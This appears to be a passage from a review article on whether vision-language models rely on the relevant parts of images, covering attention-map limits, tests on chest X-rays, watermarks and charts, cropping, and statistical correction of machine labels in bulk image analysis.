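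Less attention might be enough for an easier task, since checking whether sales were 38 million could take less visual information than reading the figure from the chart. To test whether the lower attention caused errors, Fan and colleagues increased the attention weights on the relevant object towards their level for open-ended questions, without changing the total attention on the image. Accuracy on the benchmark about small details rose by 2.0 points for yes/no questions and 2.9 points for multiple choice. On the general benchmark, both rose by about 1.3 points. Increasing attention to the whole image gave similar gains on small details but only about 0.2 points on the general benchmark, so the location of attention seems to matter more than the amount.

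This is good evidence that attention can affect the answer, but it doesn't show that lost attention explains most of the errors. The researchers used known boxes around the relevant objects, and that hint might help the model with any format. The gains are also small compared with how often answers differed between formats. On the general benchmark, three models failed a constrained version more than 15 per cent of the time after answering the open-ended question correctly. Some of those failures may be ordinary variation, since the test counted only changes from correct to wrong answers.

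Multiple choice can change how a model uses an image, which may explain part of the difference. When Salazar and colleagues gave Qwen3-VL-4B a list of possible answers, more of the information about an object's identity passed through the text tokens, while accuracy stayed about the same.

Many benchmarks that compare proprietary and open models use multiple-choice or yes/no questions. Their results may not carry over to open-ended questions about the same images, and if a comparison mixes formats, an effect of question format could look like a difference between models.

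### Why attention maps do not prove causal use

An attention map can mislead as evidence of focus, even though it resembles a picture of where the model is looking. It shows the weights in the formula but leaves out the values. The encoder also mixes information across the image, so a token drawn over an empty patch of sky may hold information about an aircraft elsewhere in the photograph.

Removing attention sinks can greatly change a model's attention map while barely changing its behaviour. Zhang and colleagues tested Qwen3-VL-8B on photographs in which a box marked the object in question. Before they removed the sinks, the token with the most attention never fell inside the box. Afterwards it did for 47 per cent of images, yet 99 per cent of the answers were unchanged. A researcher who judged the model's focus from the original map would have underestimated it. When the researchers used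 the maps to choose which part of the image to enlarge, they missed the object 78 per cent of the time with the original map and 10 per cent with the cleaned one.

*Where Reliability Lives in Vision-Language Models* (Mann, Saravanan and colleagues, 2026) tested three older open models on whether concentrated attention goes with correct answers. Across 3,090 cases, the correlation was about zero (−0.012 on one measure of concentration and 0.001 on another). Masking the 30 per cent of image patches that received the most attention lowered accuracy by 8.2 points in LLaVA-1.5 and 11.3 in PaliGemma. Hiding that much of an image would probably do some harm wherever the mask fell, so the result shows that these patches contain useful information but not that the attention map ranks them correctly.

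*Attention Without Grounding* (Sadanandan and Behzadan, 2026) directly compared attention maps with occlusion maps of the same chest X-rays. On one dataset, the rank correlation between them was −0.10 for MedGemma-4B and −0.12 for Qwen3-VL-8B, so patches that received more attention were slightly less likely to change the answer when hidden. On a second dataset, the correlation for MedGemma was about +0.06. LLaVA-RAD had a higher correlation of +0.14 on the first dataset, but 99.1 per cent of its answers were the same without the image, so there was almost no visual influence for its attention map to explain. Occlusion maps have their own problems with redundant evidence, which may explain some of the disagreement, but these results do not support using attention maps as a substitute.

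Similarity maps have a related weakness. They compare the vector for each part of an image with the vector for a word, and highlight the parts that match. In *Needle in a Patched Haystack*, Zimmermann and Boussard (2025) examined such maps from ColPali, a document search system, and found them fragile and often misleading. Even an accurate map would show where the image contains something related to a word such as "sales", and a chart may have several such places that play no part in the answer.

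Interventions are more convincing than attention maps alone because they change something and measure the result. Fan and colleagues altered the attention weights and found that accuracy changed, which a map could not have shown. Occluding parts of the image, optimising masks with gradients and copying internal states also test causes, although each tests a slightly different one. Hiding a pixel affects everything that depends on it, but when one connection is blocked, the same information can still pass through another.

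### What can be inferred about proprietary models

Outside researchers can't run these experiments on GPT, Claude or Gemini, so applying the findings to them assumes that they also use attention over visual tokens. They probably do, but the rest of their design may differ.

In Rosenfeld and colleagues' tests, the proprietary models GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash, like the open models, changed some of their answers after small shifts of the image. Encoder mixing and shifted patch boundaries could explain this, but so could a resizing step in the service or random variation. Researchers can't determine the cause from the answers alone when the intermediate stages are hidden.

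Open models with similar designs can work differently inside. InternVL3-8B and InternVL3.5-8B share an image encoder but have different language models, and Zhang and colleagues found that sinks received 2 per cent of the attention within the image in one and 24 per cent in the other. Gemma 4 depends on its sinks, while Qwen3-VL-8B hardly uses them. We therefore can't tell whether a proprietary model's background tokens affect its answers just from knowing that it is a transformer.

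Researchers can still test some predictions about proprietary models without seeing their inner workings. If irrelevant content interferes with a proprietary model as it does with Qwen2.5-VL, an unrelated photograph should lower the model's accuracy more than a black image of the same size. If the question's format affects focus, irrelevant edits should change more answers to multiple-choice questions than to open-ended ones, after correction for run-to-run variation and guessing. These results would show that the proprietary model has the same weakness, but not that the interference happens the same way inside it.

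## Studies of real analysis tasks, and what they imply for a pipeline

A benchmark usually gives a model an image and a question, but a working pipeline, in which software sends thousands of images to a model and adds up the answers, may also include a doctor's report, a watermark, a scanner's border or a page of instructions. Studies in medicine, astronomy and social science show how such additions can change the answers. Few of these studies isolated the effect of irrelevant pixels, so most are only indirect evidence about focus.

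### A written report can displace the image

*ModaLens* (2026) measured how much a model uses a chest X-ray when it also has the radiologist's written report. The open model MedGemma-27B answered 14 questions about each of 3,199 cases from 293 patients. It received each case once with its own X-ray and once with an X-ray from another study, while the question and report stayed the same. Swapping the X-ray changed the answer in 4.26 per cent of trials with the report and 20.94 per cent without it.

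This is good evidence that text can displace an image, and an experiment on the model's attention also supports it. Blocking attention to the report from the early layers onwards raised the flip rate towards its level without a report, while blocking it only from layer 32 onwards had no effect.

However, some of the unchanged answers were probably correct, because the replacement X-ray usually came from the same patient, and two X-rays of one patient often show the same findings. If the report and the new X-ray disagree, it is also unclear which the model should follow. And because the swap replaces the whole image, the flip rate measures sensitivity to the image but doesn't show whether the model focused on the lungs or on a label in the corner.

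A model that depends on text can also look reliable. *PSF-Med* (2026) reworded questions about chest X-rays and counted how often the answers changed. They changed 9.4 per cent of the time for MedGemma-27B and 18.2 per cent for the smaller MedGemma-4B. But 85.0 per cent of the larger model's answers stayed the same without the image, compared with 66.4 per cent of the smaller model's. Anyone who chose between them on consistency alone would have picked the model that depended less on the X-ray.

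### Hiding the finding in a chest X-ray

*Vision-language models for chest radiography do not always need the image* (Lotfinia, Ziegelmayer and colleagues, 2026) came closer to measuring focus. The researchers asked eight open systems 2,548 yes-or-no questions, most of them about whether an X-ray showed a particular finding. They then replaced the X-ray with one from another patient, for whom the correct answer was either the same or the opposite. For 452 questions, radiologists had marked where the finding was, and the researchers also blacked out either that region or one of equal size elsewhere. The table gives the share of originally correct answers that changed, for the five systems that received both image and text.

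| Model | Swap, same correct answer | Swap, opposite correct answer | Marked region hidden | Equal region elsewhere hidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-26B | 22.3% | 53.6% | 29.8% | 9.6% |
| MedGemma-1.5-4B | 23.9% | 53.5% | 33.5% | 15.3% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 25.7% | 48.4% | 17.5% | 13.5% |
| Mistral-Small-4-119B | 13.6% | 15.0% | too few cases | too few cases |
| LLaVA-Med-7B | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

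Gemma and MedGemma responded more to the finding than to the control region. Qwen3-VL responded only slightly more to the finding, with a difference of 4.0 points and a 95 per cent confidence interval from 0.3 to 8.0. Mistral changed its answers about equally often whether or not the correct answer had changed. LLaVA-Med answered yes to every question, so irrelevant edits never changed its answers, but those answers were useless for finding disease.

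The results depended on the position of the control region, which was usually the mirror image of the marked region, on the other side of the chest. When Lotfinia and colleagues moved it to a far corner, the difference rose to 7.7 points for Qwen3-VL and to about 27 and 28 points for Gemma and MedGemma. A corner often contains little, while the mirrored region may contain real evidence. Fluid in the lungs, for example, often affects both sides, and answers about this condition were among the least stable under the mirrored mask.

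Accuracy alone would have hidden much of this. A text-only version of MedGemma scored 55.3 per cent on the full set of questions, more than LLaVA-Med or Mistral scored with the X-rays. The models were also no more confident when a correct answer depended on the marked region, so a pipeline that keeps only confident answers will not necessarily keep the ones based on the relevant part of the image. The study tested only open systems, so it does not show whether proprietary models do better.

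### Patient data, galaxies and private photographs

Hospitals have to remove names, dates and other identifying details before they share medical images, and some of these details appear as text in the image itself. In *Exploring AI-Based System Design for Pixel-Level Protected Health Information Detection*, GPT-4o detected such details well in crops but less well in whole images. The rest of the image may have distracted the model, but cropping also makes small text larger and locates it for the model. A test of focus would keep the text the same size and grey out everything else.

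*Radio Astronomy in the Era of Vision-Language Models* (2025) tested different prompts for classifying radio galaxies as brightest near the centre or brightest at the edges. One prompt included a diagram of the classes and told the model to remember the features but ignore the diagram when classifying. Another gave only written descriptions. Results varied with the layout and order of the prompt. The galaxies did not change, so this is evidence of sensitivity to the prompt, not to irrelevant parts of the galaxy image. The diagram might have distracted the model, but the prompts' wording also differed. An astronomer who changed the prompt halfway through a survey could create a false difference between the galaxies classified before and after the change.

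In *On the Robustness of Vision-Language Models in Zero-shot Privacy Classification* (2025), open models judged whether photographs were private. Adding specks of noise to one private photograph changed the answers of one model, Phi-3-V, from leaning towards "public" to undecided. Like other tests with whole-image noise, this one measures robustness more than focus. It also exposes a weakness in the software that recorded the answers. One of Phi-3-V's responses leaned towards "public" but lacked the required "[Yes]" or "[No]", and it received the correct label only because the software recorded it as private by default.

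Labelling a private photograph as public may expose someone, while the opposite error usually just keeps a harmless picture out of a collection. Defaulting to "private" is therefore sensible for protecting people, but it would inflate an estimate of how many photographs are private. Because two models with the same flip rate can cause very different amounts of harm, a study of such a task should report each direction of error separately.

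### How labelling errors distort rates and comparisons

Suppose a trait is present in 10 per cent of images, and the model mislabels 5 per cent of the images with the trait and 5 per cent of those without it. Of every 1,000 images, 100 have the trait, and the model correctly labels 95 of them. It also labels 45 of the other 900 as having the trait. The measured rate is therefore 14 per cent, and almost a third of the 140 images labelled as having the trait don't have it.

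With θ for the true rate and f for the share of labels that are wrong, the measured rate is

$$p = \theta(1-f) + (1-\theta)f = \theta + f(1-2\theta).$$

The errors cancel only if half of the images have the trait. The distortion is worse when the trait is rarer, and a true rate of 1 per cent would appear as 5.9 per cent. The calculation is the same whether the errors come from run-to-run variation or from a repeatable response to irrelevant pixels.

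Comparisons are safer when the error rate is the same everywhere. With 5 per cent of labels wrong at two hospitals, a true difference of 10 points appears as 9. The serious problem arises when irrelevant content differs between the groups, for example if a watermark or scanner border makes the model wrong on 8 per cent of images at site B but 2 per cent at site A.

| Situation | True rate, site A | Measured rate, site A | True rate, site B | Measured rate, site B |
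|---|---|---|---|---|
| No real difference | 10% | 11.6% | 10% | 16.4% |
| Trait more common at site A | 15% | 16.4% | 10% | 16.4% |

In the first case, the border creates a false difference of 4.8 points, and in the second it completely hides a real difference of 5 points. More data won't correct these errors and will make the wrong conclusion look more certain. With 1,000 images per site, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the false difference runs from 1.8 to 7.8 points, and with 10,000 it runs from 3.8 to 5.8. *Benchmarking Debiasing Methods for LLM-based Parameter Estimates* (2025) calls this result of adding more machine labels "precisely inaccurate".

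Watermarks can have effects of this size, at least in some models. Xu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *How does Watermarking Affect Visual Language Models in Document Understanding?*, added half-transparent marks to documents and tested four open models. On one set of chart questions, InternVL2.5-8B lost 36 per cent of its accuracy when the marks were scattered over the page, while Qwen2.5-VL-7B lost 7 per cent. Marks containing the word "MARK" reduced accuracy by an average of 14 per cent, compared with 9 per cent for plain rectangles, so covering the text can't explain the whole effect. The marks covered between 10 and 80 per cent of the page, so a small stamp in the margin would probably have less effect.

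Labelling errors can reverse a finding. Zhu and Gligorić (2026), in *Paying for Too Many Tokens?*, used GPT-4o-mini to label the sentiment of 900 short clips from the television series *Friends*. Transcripts without video frames gave the highest accuracy, 61.0 per cent. Main characters were more likely than supporting ones to express negative sentiment according to the human labels, but less likely according to the labels from the transcripts, and both results were statistically significant. Zhu and Gligorić suggest that the errors were linked to whether a character was main or supporting because main characters have more emotionally varied dialogue.

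They also had the model assign one of 18 hashtags to each of 900 TikTok videos. It labelled more than 80 per cent correctly, but put 10.7 per cent under "funnyvideos" when the true figure was 5.0 per cent. The creators had chosen the "true" hashtags, perhaps to attract viewers, so some of the disagreements may not be model errors. Neither experiment edited irrelevant pixels, but both show that high accuracy does not guarantee a trustworthy rate or comparison, whatever causes the errors.

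### Cropping to the relevant region

The most direct safeguard is to remove irrelevant pixels before the model receives the image. Mundra, Mondal and colleagues (2026), in *What do MLLMs know about "Waldo"?*, tested this on crowded scenes that contained, on average, 48 other objects of the same kind as the target. Cropping to a 768-pixel square around the target raised the average accuracy of 13 open models from 39.5 to 48.2 per cent.

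Some of that gain could have come from enlarging the object. Mundra and colleagues therefore kept the image the same size and greyed out everything outside a window around the object. For most models, accuracy rose as the window shrank. Blurring the surroundings or painting over the other objects generally helped too. Together, these tests are fairly strong evidence that irrelevant content itself was part of the problem, although greying out the surroundings also makes the object more conspicuous.

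A crop can be too tight. With 512-pixel squares, five of the 13 models did worse than with the larger crop, and Qwen3-VL-32B lost most of its gain, falling from 55.0 to 48.9 per cent. According to *Learning to Look Again* (2026), a tight crop also loses context, such as the axis of a chart or the unit of a number. Its method trains a model to choose the crop, and the chosen crops covered about 31 per cent of the image on average, which leaves room for some context.

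A crop can also make the wrong evidence too prominent. In an example from *LookWise* (Shen, Huang and colleagues, 2026), a model correctly answered "speeding" when asked what was prohibited on a street, but answered "slow down" after it also received a close-up of a "SLOW DOWN" sign. *LookWise* therefore adds a crop only when the model's confidence in its first answer is low. This saves computation, but it requires token probabilities and can't correct the model's confident mistakes.

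Supplying the crop alongside the full image preserves the context. In *Look Where It Counts* (2026), this raised accuracy from about 70 to 85 per cent on 115 questions about small details. Each of the three open models chose its own crop from 16 candidates, picking the one that made its answer probabilities most concentrated. The full images had been shrunk to at most 1,280 pixels, so the gain may come mainly from restored detail. Because the full image still includes the irrelevant pixels, the method may do little for a model that responds to a watermark.

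Choosing a crop also adds a step that can fail. In *Visual CoT Makes VLMs Smarter but More Fragile*, Xu, Wang and colleagues (2025) compared two 7-billion-parameter models with and without a step of cropping the image before answering. Various kinds of noise and deliberate attacks reduced accuracy by an average of 26.3 per cent with cropping and 18.6 per cent without it. Accuracy fell more when the noise made the models crop the wrong place.

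Cropping still gave higher accuracy in 79 of 96 comparisons. The percentages are unstable because some starting scores were very low. On scanned receipts, one kind of distortion raised LLaVA-1.5's accuracy without cropping from 9 to 17 per cent, which counted as −89 per cent in the average drop. The models are old and small, and the noise covered the whole image. The result is a good reason to test a cropping step on poor-quality images, but only weak evidence against using one.

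Cropping is easiest and safest when the relevant region is always in the same place, such as a field on a standard form. Otherwise, a detector has to find the region. If the detector fails more often on one site's images, cropping will itself introduce a false difference between sites.

### Removing only the harmful distractions

BYOVLA, a 2024 method for models that turn camera images and instructions into robot movements, was more selective. A vision-language model first listed the parts of the scene that didn't matter for the task. The method then disturbed each part and measured how much the robot's planned movement changed. It painted over or recoloured only the parts that had a large effect.

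For bulk analysis, the same idea would mean masking a logo only if it changes the answers. This preserves more context than cropping, but testing five regions in each of 10,000 images would take at least 50,000 extra calls. Testing a few hundred images would take fewer calls, and any border or stamp that changed the answers could then be masked throughout the collection. The masking should be the same at every site, since covering a watermark at only one would create a new difference between sites. If the vision-language model wrongly lists a chart's axis as irrelevant, the method may erase evidence, because it masks listed regions that strongly affect the answer, as an axis does.

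### Repeated queries and fixed versions

Repeating each query helps to the extent that the errors are random. In the example with a 10 per cent trait, suppose every submission has an independent 5 per cent chance of being wrong. Taking the majority of three answers reduces the error rate to 0.7 per cent and the measured rate from 14 to 10.6 per cent. If a watermark instead causes wrong answers on the same 5 per cent of images every time, the measured rate stays at 14 per cent, although the researcher pays for three times as many queries.

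Voting can also lower accuracy when a model's usual answer is wrong. Mundra and colleagues had models reason through each question five times and took the majority answer. Compared with answering directly, this raised InternVL3-14B's accuracy from 36 to 42 per cent but lowered Qwen3-VL-32B's from 46 to 40. For most pipelines, repeating the analysis on a few hundred images to measure the variation is probably better than repeating it on all of them.

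Savings elsewhere in the pipeline can pay for some repetition. Zhu and Gligorić estimated that labelling a TikTok video with GPT-4o-mini cost about 34 cents using one frame per second, but 0.7 cents using 16 frames combined into a single image. In a separate test of 100 videos with Gemini, using the combined image gave results close to those for the full video with about 15 per cent of the tokens.

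The model version should stay fixed for the whole analysis. Mixing images from different sites in every batch spreads the effect of an unnoticed update across all the sites. Providers eventually withdraw old versions, so a study that will add new images for years must either use an open model or relabel a sample of old images after each version change.

### Human labels and statistical correction

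The most general safeguard is to have people label a random sample of the images and use the sample to correct the total. This works whatever causes the errors, and for proprietary models too, because it needs only their answers. Suppose the model labels 14 per cent of 10,000 images as having a trait. In a random sample of 200, it labels 28 as having the trait, while people find it in 20. The model overestimates by 8 in 200, or 4 percentage points, so the corrected rate is 10 per cent.

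This method is called prediction-powered inference. With Ŷ for the model's label, Y for the human label and m for the number of images with both, *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) gives the estimate as

$$\hat\theta = \hat p - \frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m}(\hat Y_j - Y_j).$$

If n is the number of images with only a model label, and errors are equally likely in both directions, its variance is

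$$\mathrm{Var}(\hat\theta) = \frac{p(1-p)}{n} + \frac{f-(p-\theta)^2}{m}.$$

In the example, the 95 per cent margin of error is about 3.1 points. With the 200 human labels alone it would be 4.2 points, and matching the corrected estimate's precision without the model would take about 350 human labels. The saving is modest because nearly all the remaining uncertainty comes from the small human sample. Narrowing the margin to one point would take about 3,500 human labels. If the model got more than about 10 per cent of its labels wrong, this simple correction would be less precise than using the human labels alone.

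Correcting a comparison between groups requires human labels from every group. At the two sites with different borders, the model overestimates by 1.6 and 6.4 points. Subtracting the average error of 4.0 points from both estimates gives 7.6 and 12.4 per cent, which leaves the false difference of 4.8 points unchanged. With 200 labels from each site and a separate correction for each, the expected difference is correctly zero, with a margin of about 4.4 points.

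With 100 human labels, all 18 true hashtag rates fell inside Zhu and Gligorić's corrected 95 per cent intervals. The correction lowered the estimate for "funnyvideos" from 10.7 to 7.0 per cent, with an interval from 3.1 to 11.0. But it made some estimates worse, including the one for "homedecor", whose error grew from 0.7 to 1.8 points. For the sentiment of main and supporting characters, the correction restored the right direction for negative sentiment, but the interval was too wide to rule out the opposite direction. They recommend about 100 human labels for simple rates and at least 200 for regressions. They also advise using one sample to choose a prompt or model and another for the final correction, since a configuration may look good on the first sample partly by luck.

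A related method, design-based supervised learning, corrects each image's label before the statistical analysis. With ĝ for the model's label, R equal to 1 if a person checked the image and 0 otherwise, and π for the probability that the researcher selected that image for checking, *Using Imperfect Surrogates for Downstream Inference* (2023) defines the corrected label as

$$\tilde Y_i = \hat g_i + \frac{R_i}{\pi_i}\,(Y_i - \hat g_i).$$

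If people check one image in 50, each error they find counts as 50, to account for similar errors in the unchecked images. The researcher can check more images from a troublesome scanner, as long as they know each image's probability of being selected. *Active Measurement* (Hamilton, Lai and colleagues, 2025) uses the model's predictions to decide which images people should label.

In *Correcting the Measurement Errors of AI-Assisted Labeling in Image Analysis*, Rister Portinari Maranca, Chung and colleagues (2025) applied design-based supervised learning to photographs of protests, images shared on Twitter and news coverage of migrant caravans. They found that even small labelling errors could cause substantial bias and invalid confidence intervals. Zhu and Gligorić report that a few hundred human labels were enough to restore valid intervals in this work when machine labels were 90 per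 cent accurate.

All these methods treat the human labels as correct. If the human labellers are also misled by the scanner border, the correction will reproduce their mistake. *Design-Based Supervised Learning with Noisy Human Labels* (2026) addresses this by having part of the human sample checked again to a higher standard, which requires more expert time. Correcting a total also leaves the individual labels unchanged, so a hospital that uses the answers to decide which patients to call back still needs a model that is right about each image.

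### A test before deployment

A researcher can find many of these problems before labelling the whole collection. The example below is for the two sites with different scanner borders, in a study where the researcher hopes to detect a 5-point difference in the trait. The limits are illustrative, and another study would need its own.

| Part of the test | What the researcher submits | Pass rule |
|---|---|---|
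| Identical repeats | 1,000 randomly chosen images, each submitted twice | The answers differ on at most 2% of images |
| Irrelevant edits | The same 1,000 images with the other site's border | The share of "yes" answers shifts by less than 2 points, including the margin of error |
| Relevant edits | 200 images edited so that the correct answer changes | At least 90% of answers change correctly, with a lower confidence limit above 85% |

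Swapping the borders is more informative than adding random noise because it reproduces the actual difference between the sites. As in any paired experiment, the researcher needs to leave the relevant region untouched and make sure the new border doesn't cause the service to resize the image.

Suppose the new border changes 12 answers from no to yes and 8 from yes to no. The share of "yes" answers rises by 0.4 points, with a margin of 0.9, so the shift is at most about 1.3 points and the model passes. If the same proportions came from 200 images, the upper limit would be 2.4 points and the model would fail. The rule should work this way because one that passed any model without a statistically significant shift would be easiest to pass with a tiny sample.

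The images for this part need to be a random sample of the collection. Benchmarks often contain equal numbers of images with and without a trait, so equal error rates in both directions cancel out. If a border made the model wrong on an extra 5 per cent of images in each group, the measured share of images with the trait would not shift in a balanced test, but it would shift by 4 points in a collection where 10 per cent of images have the trait. Because opposite changes can cancel out, the gross number of changes, 20 in this example, is also worth comparing with the repeats.

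Relevant edits catch models that ignore the image. LLaVA-Med would pass the first two parts perfectly and fail the third. X-rays are hard to edit convincingly, but swapping in another patient's X-ray can work instead, as it did for Lotfinia and colleagues. The best of their five models changed only 54 per cent of its correct answers when it should have, so none would have come close to 90 per cent. They also set their rule for classifying the models before they ran the swap that changed the correct answer. A pass rule should likewise be set before testing, because it is tempting to relax a limit after a favourite model narrowly misses it.

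Someone who knows the subject has to decide which edits are irrelevant. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *MedQA-MM*, point out that an arrow on a medical image may reveal the answer or define the question, and that a chest tube may be a distraction or the subject of the question. Their results also support running the questions without the images as an easy extra check. Across six sets of medical questions, open models averaged 62.6 per cent with all the material and 54.0 per cent without the images. If a pipeline's answers barely change when the images are missing, there is little point in testing its focus.

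This test takes 3,200 calls, or about 16 per cent of the cost of labelling 20,000 images once. It has to be run again after any change to the model, prompt, image size or reasoning setting. A pass covers only the edits tested, so a model unaffected by the borders may still respond to a new kind of stamp. The random sample of human labels still helps protect against causes of error that nobody thought to test.

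If a model fails on irrelevant edits, the researcher can mask or standardise the border, choose another model, or plan for a larger human sample from each site. With an open model, they can also train it to give consistent answers with and without the distraction. If the model fails on relevant edits, the problem is more serious, because the statistical correction would then rely almost entirely on the human labels.

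### What open weights contribute

Downloadable weights make an analysis easier to reproduce. Another researcher can run the same model years later, using the same image resizing, prompt and software, and check whether the labels match. This is impossible with a proprietary model once its maker withdraws it.

A model can be reproducible without being focused, though. A saved copy of LLaVA-Med will keep answering yes to every question about a chest X-ray. InternVL2.5 and Qwen2.5-VL both have open weights, but the same watermarks harmed one model's performance far more than the other's. If a proprietary model passes the test and the available open ones fail, it may be the better choice for a one-off analysis. The researcher can save the submitted images, prompts, model version and every response, so others can check the statistics and the human labels even if they can't run the model again.
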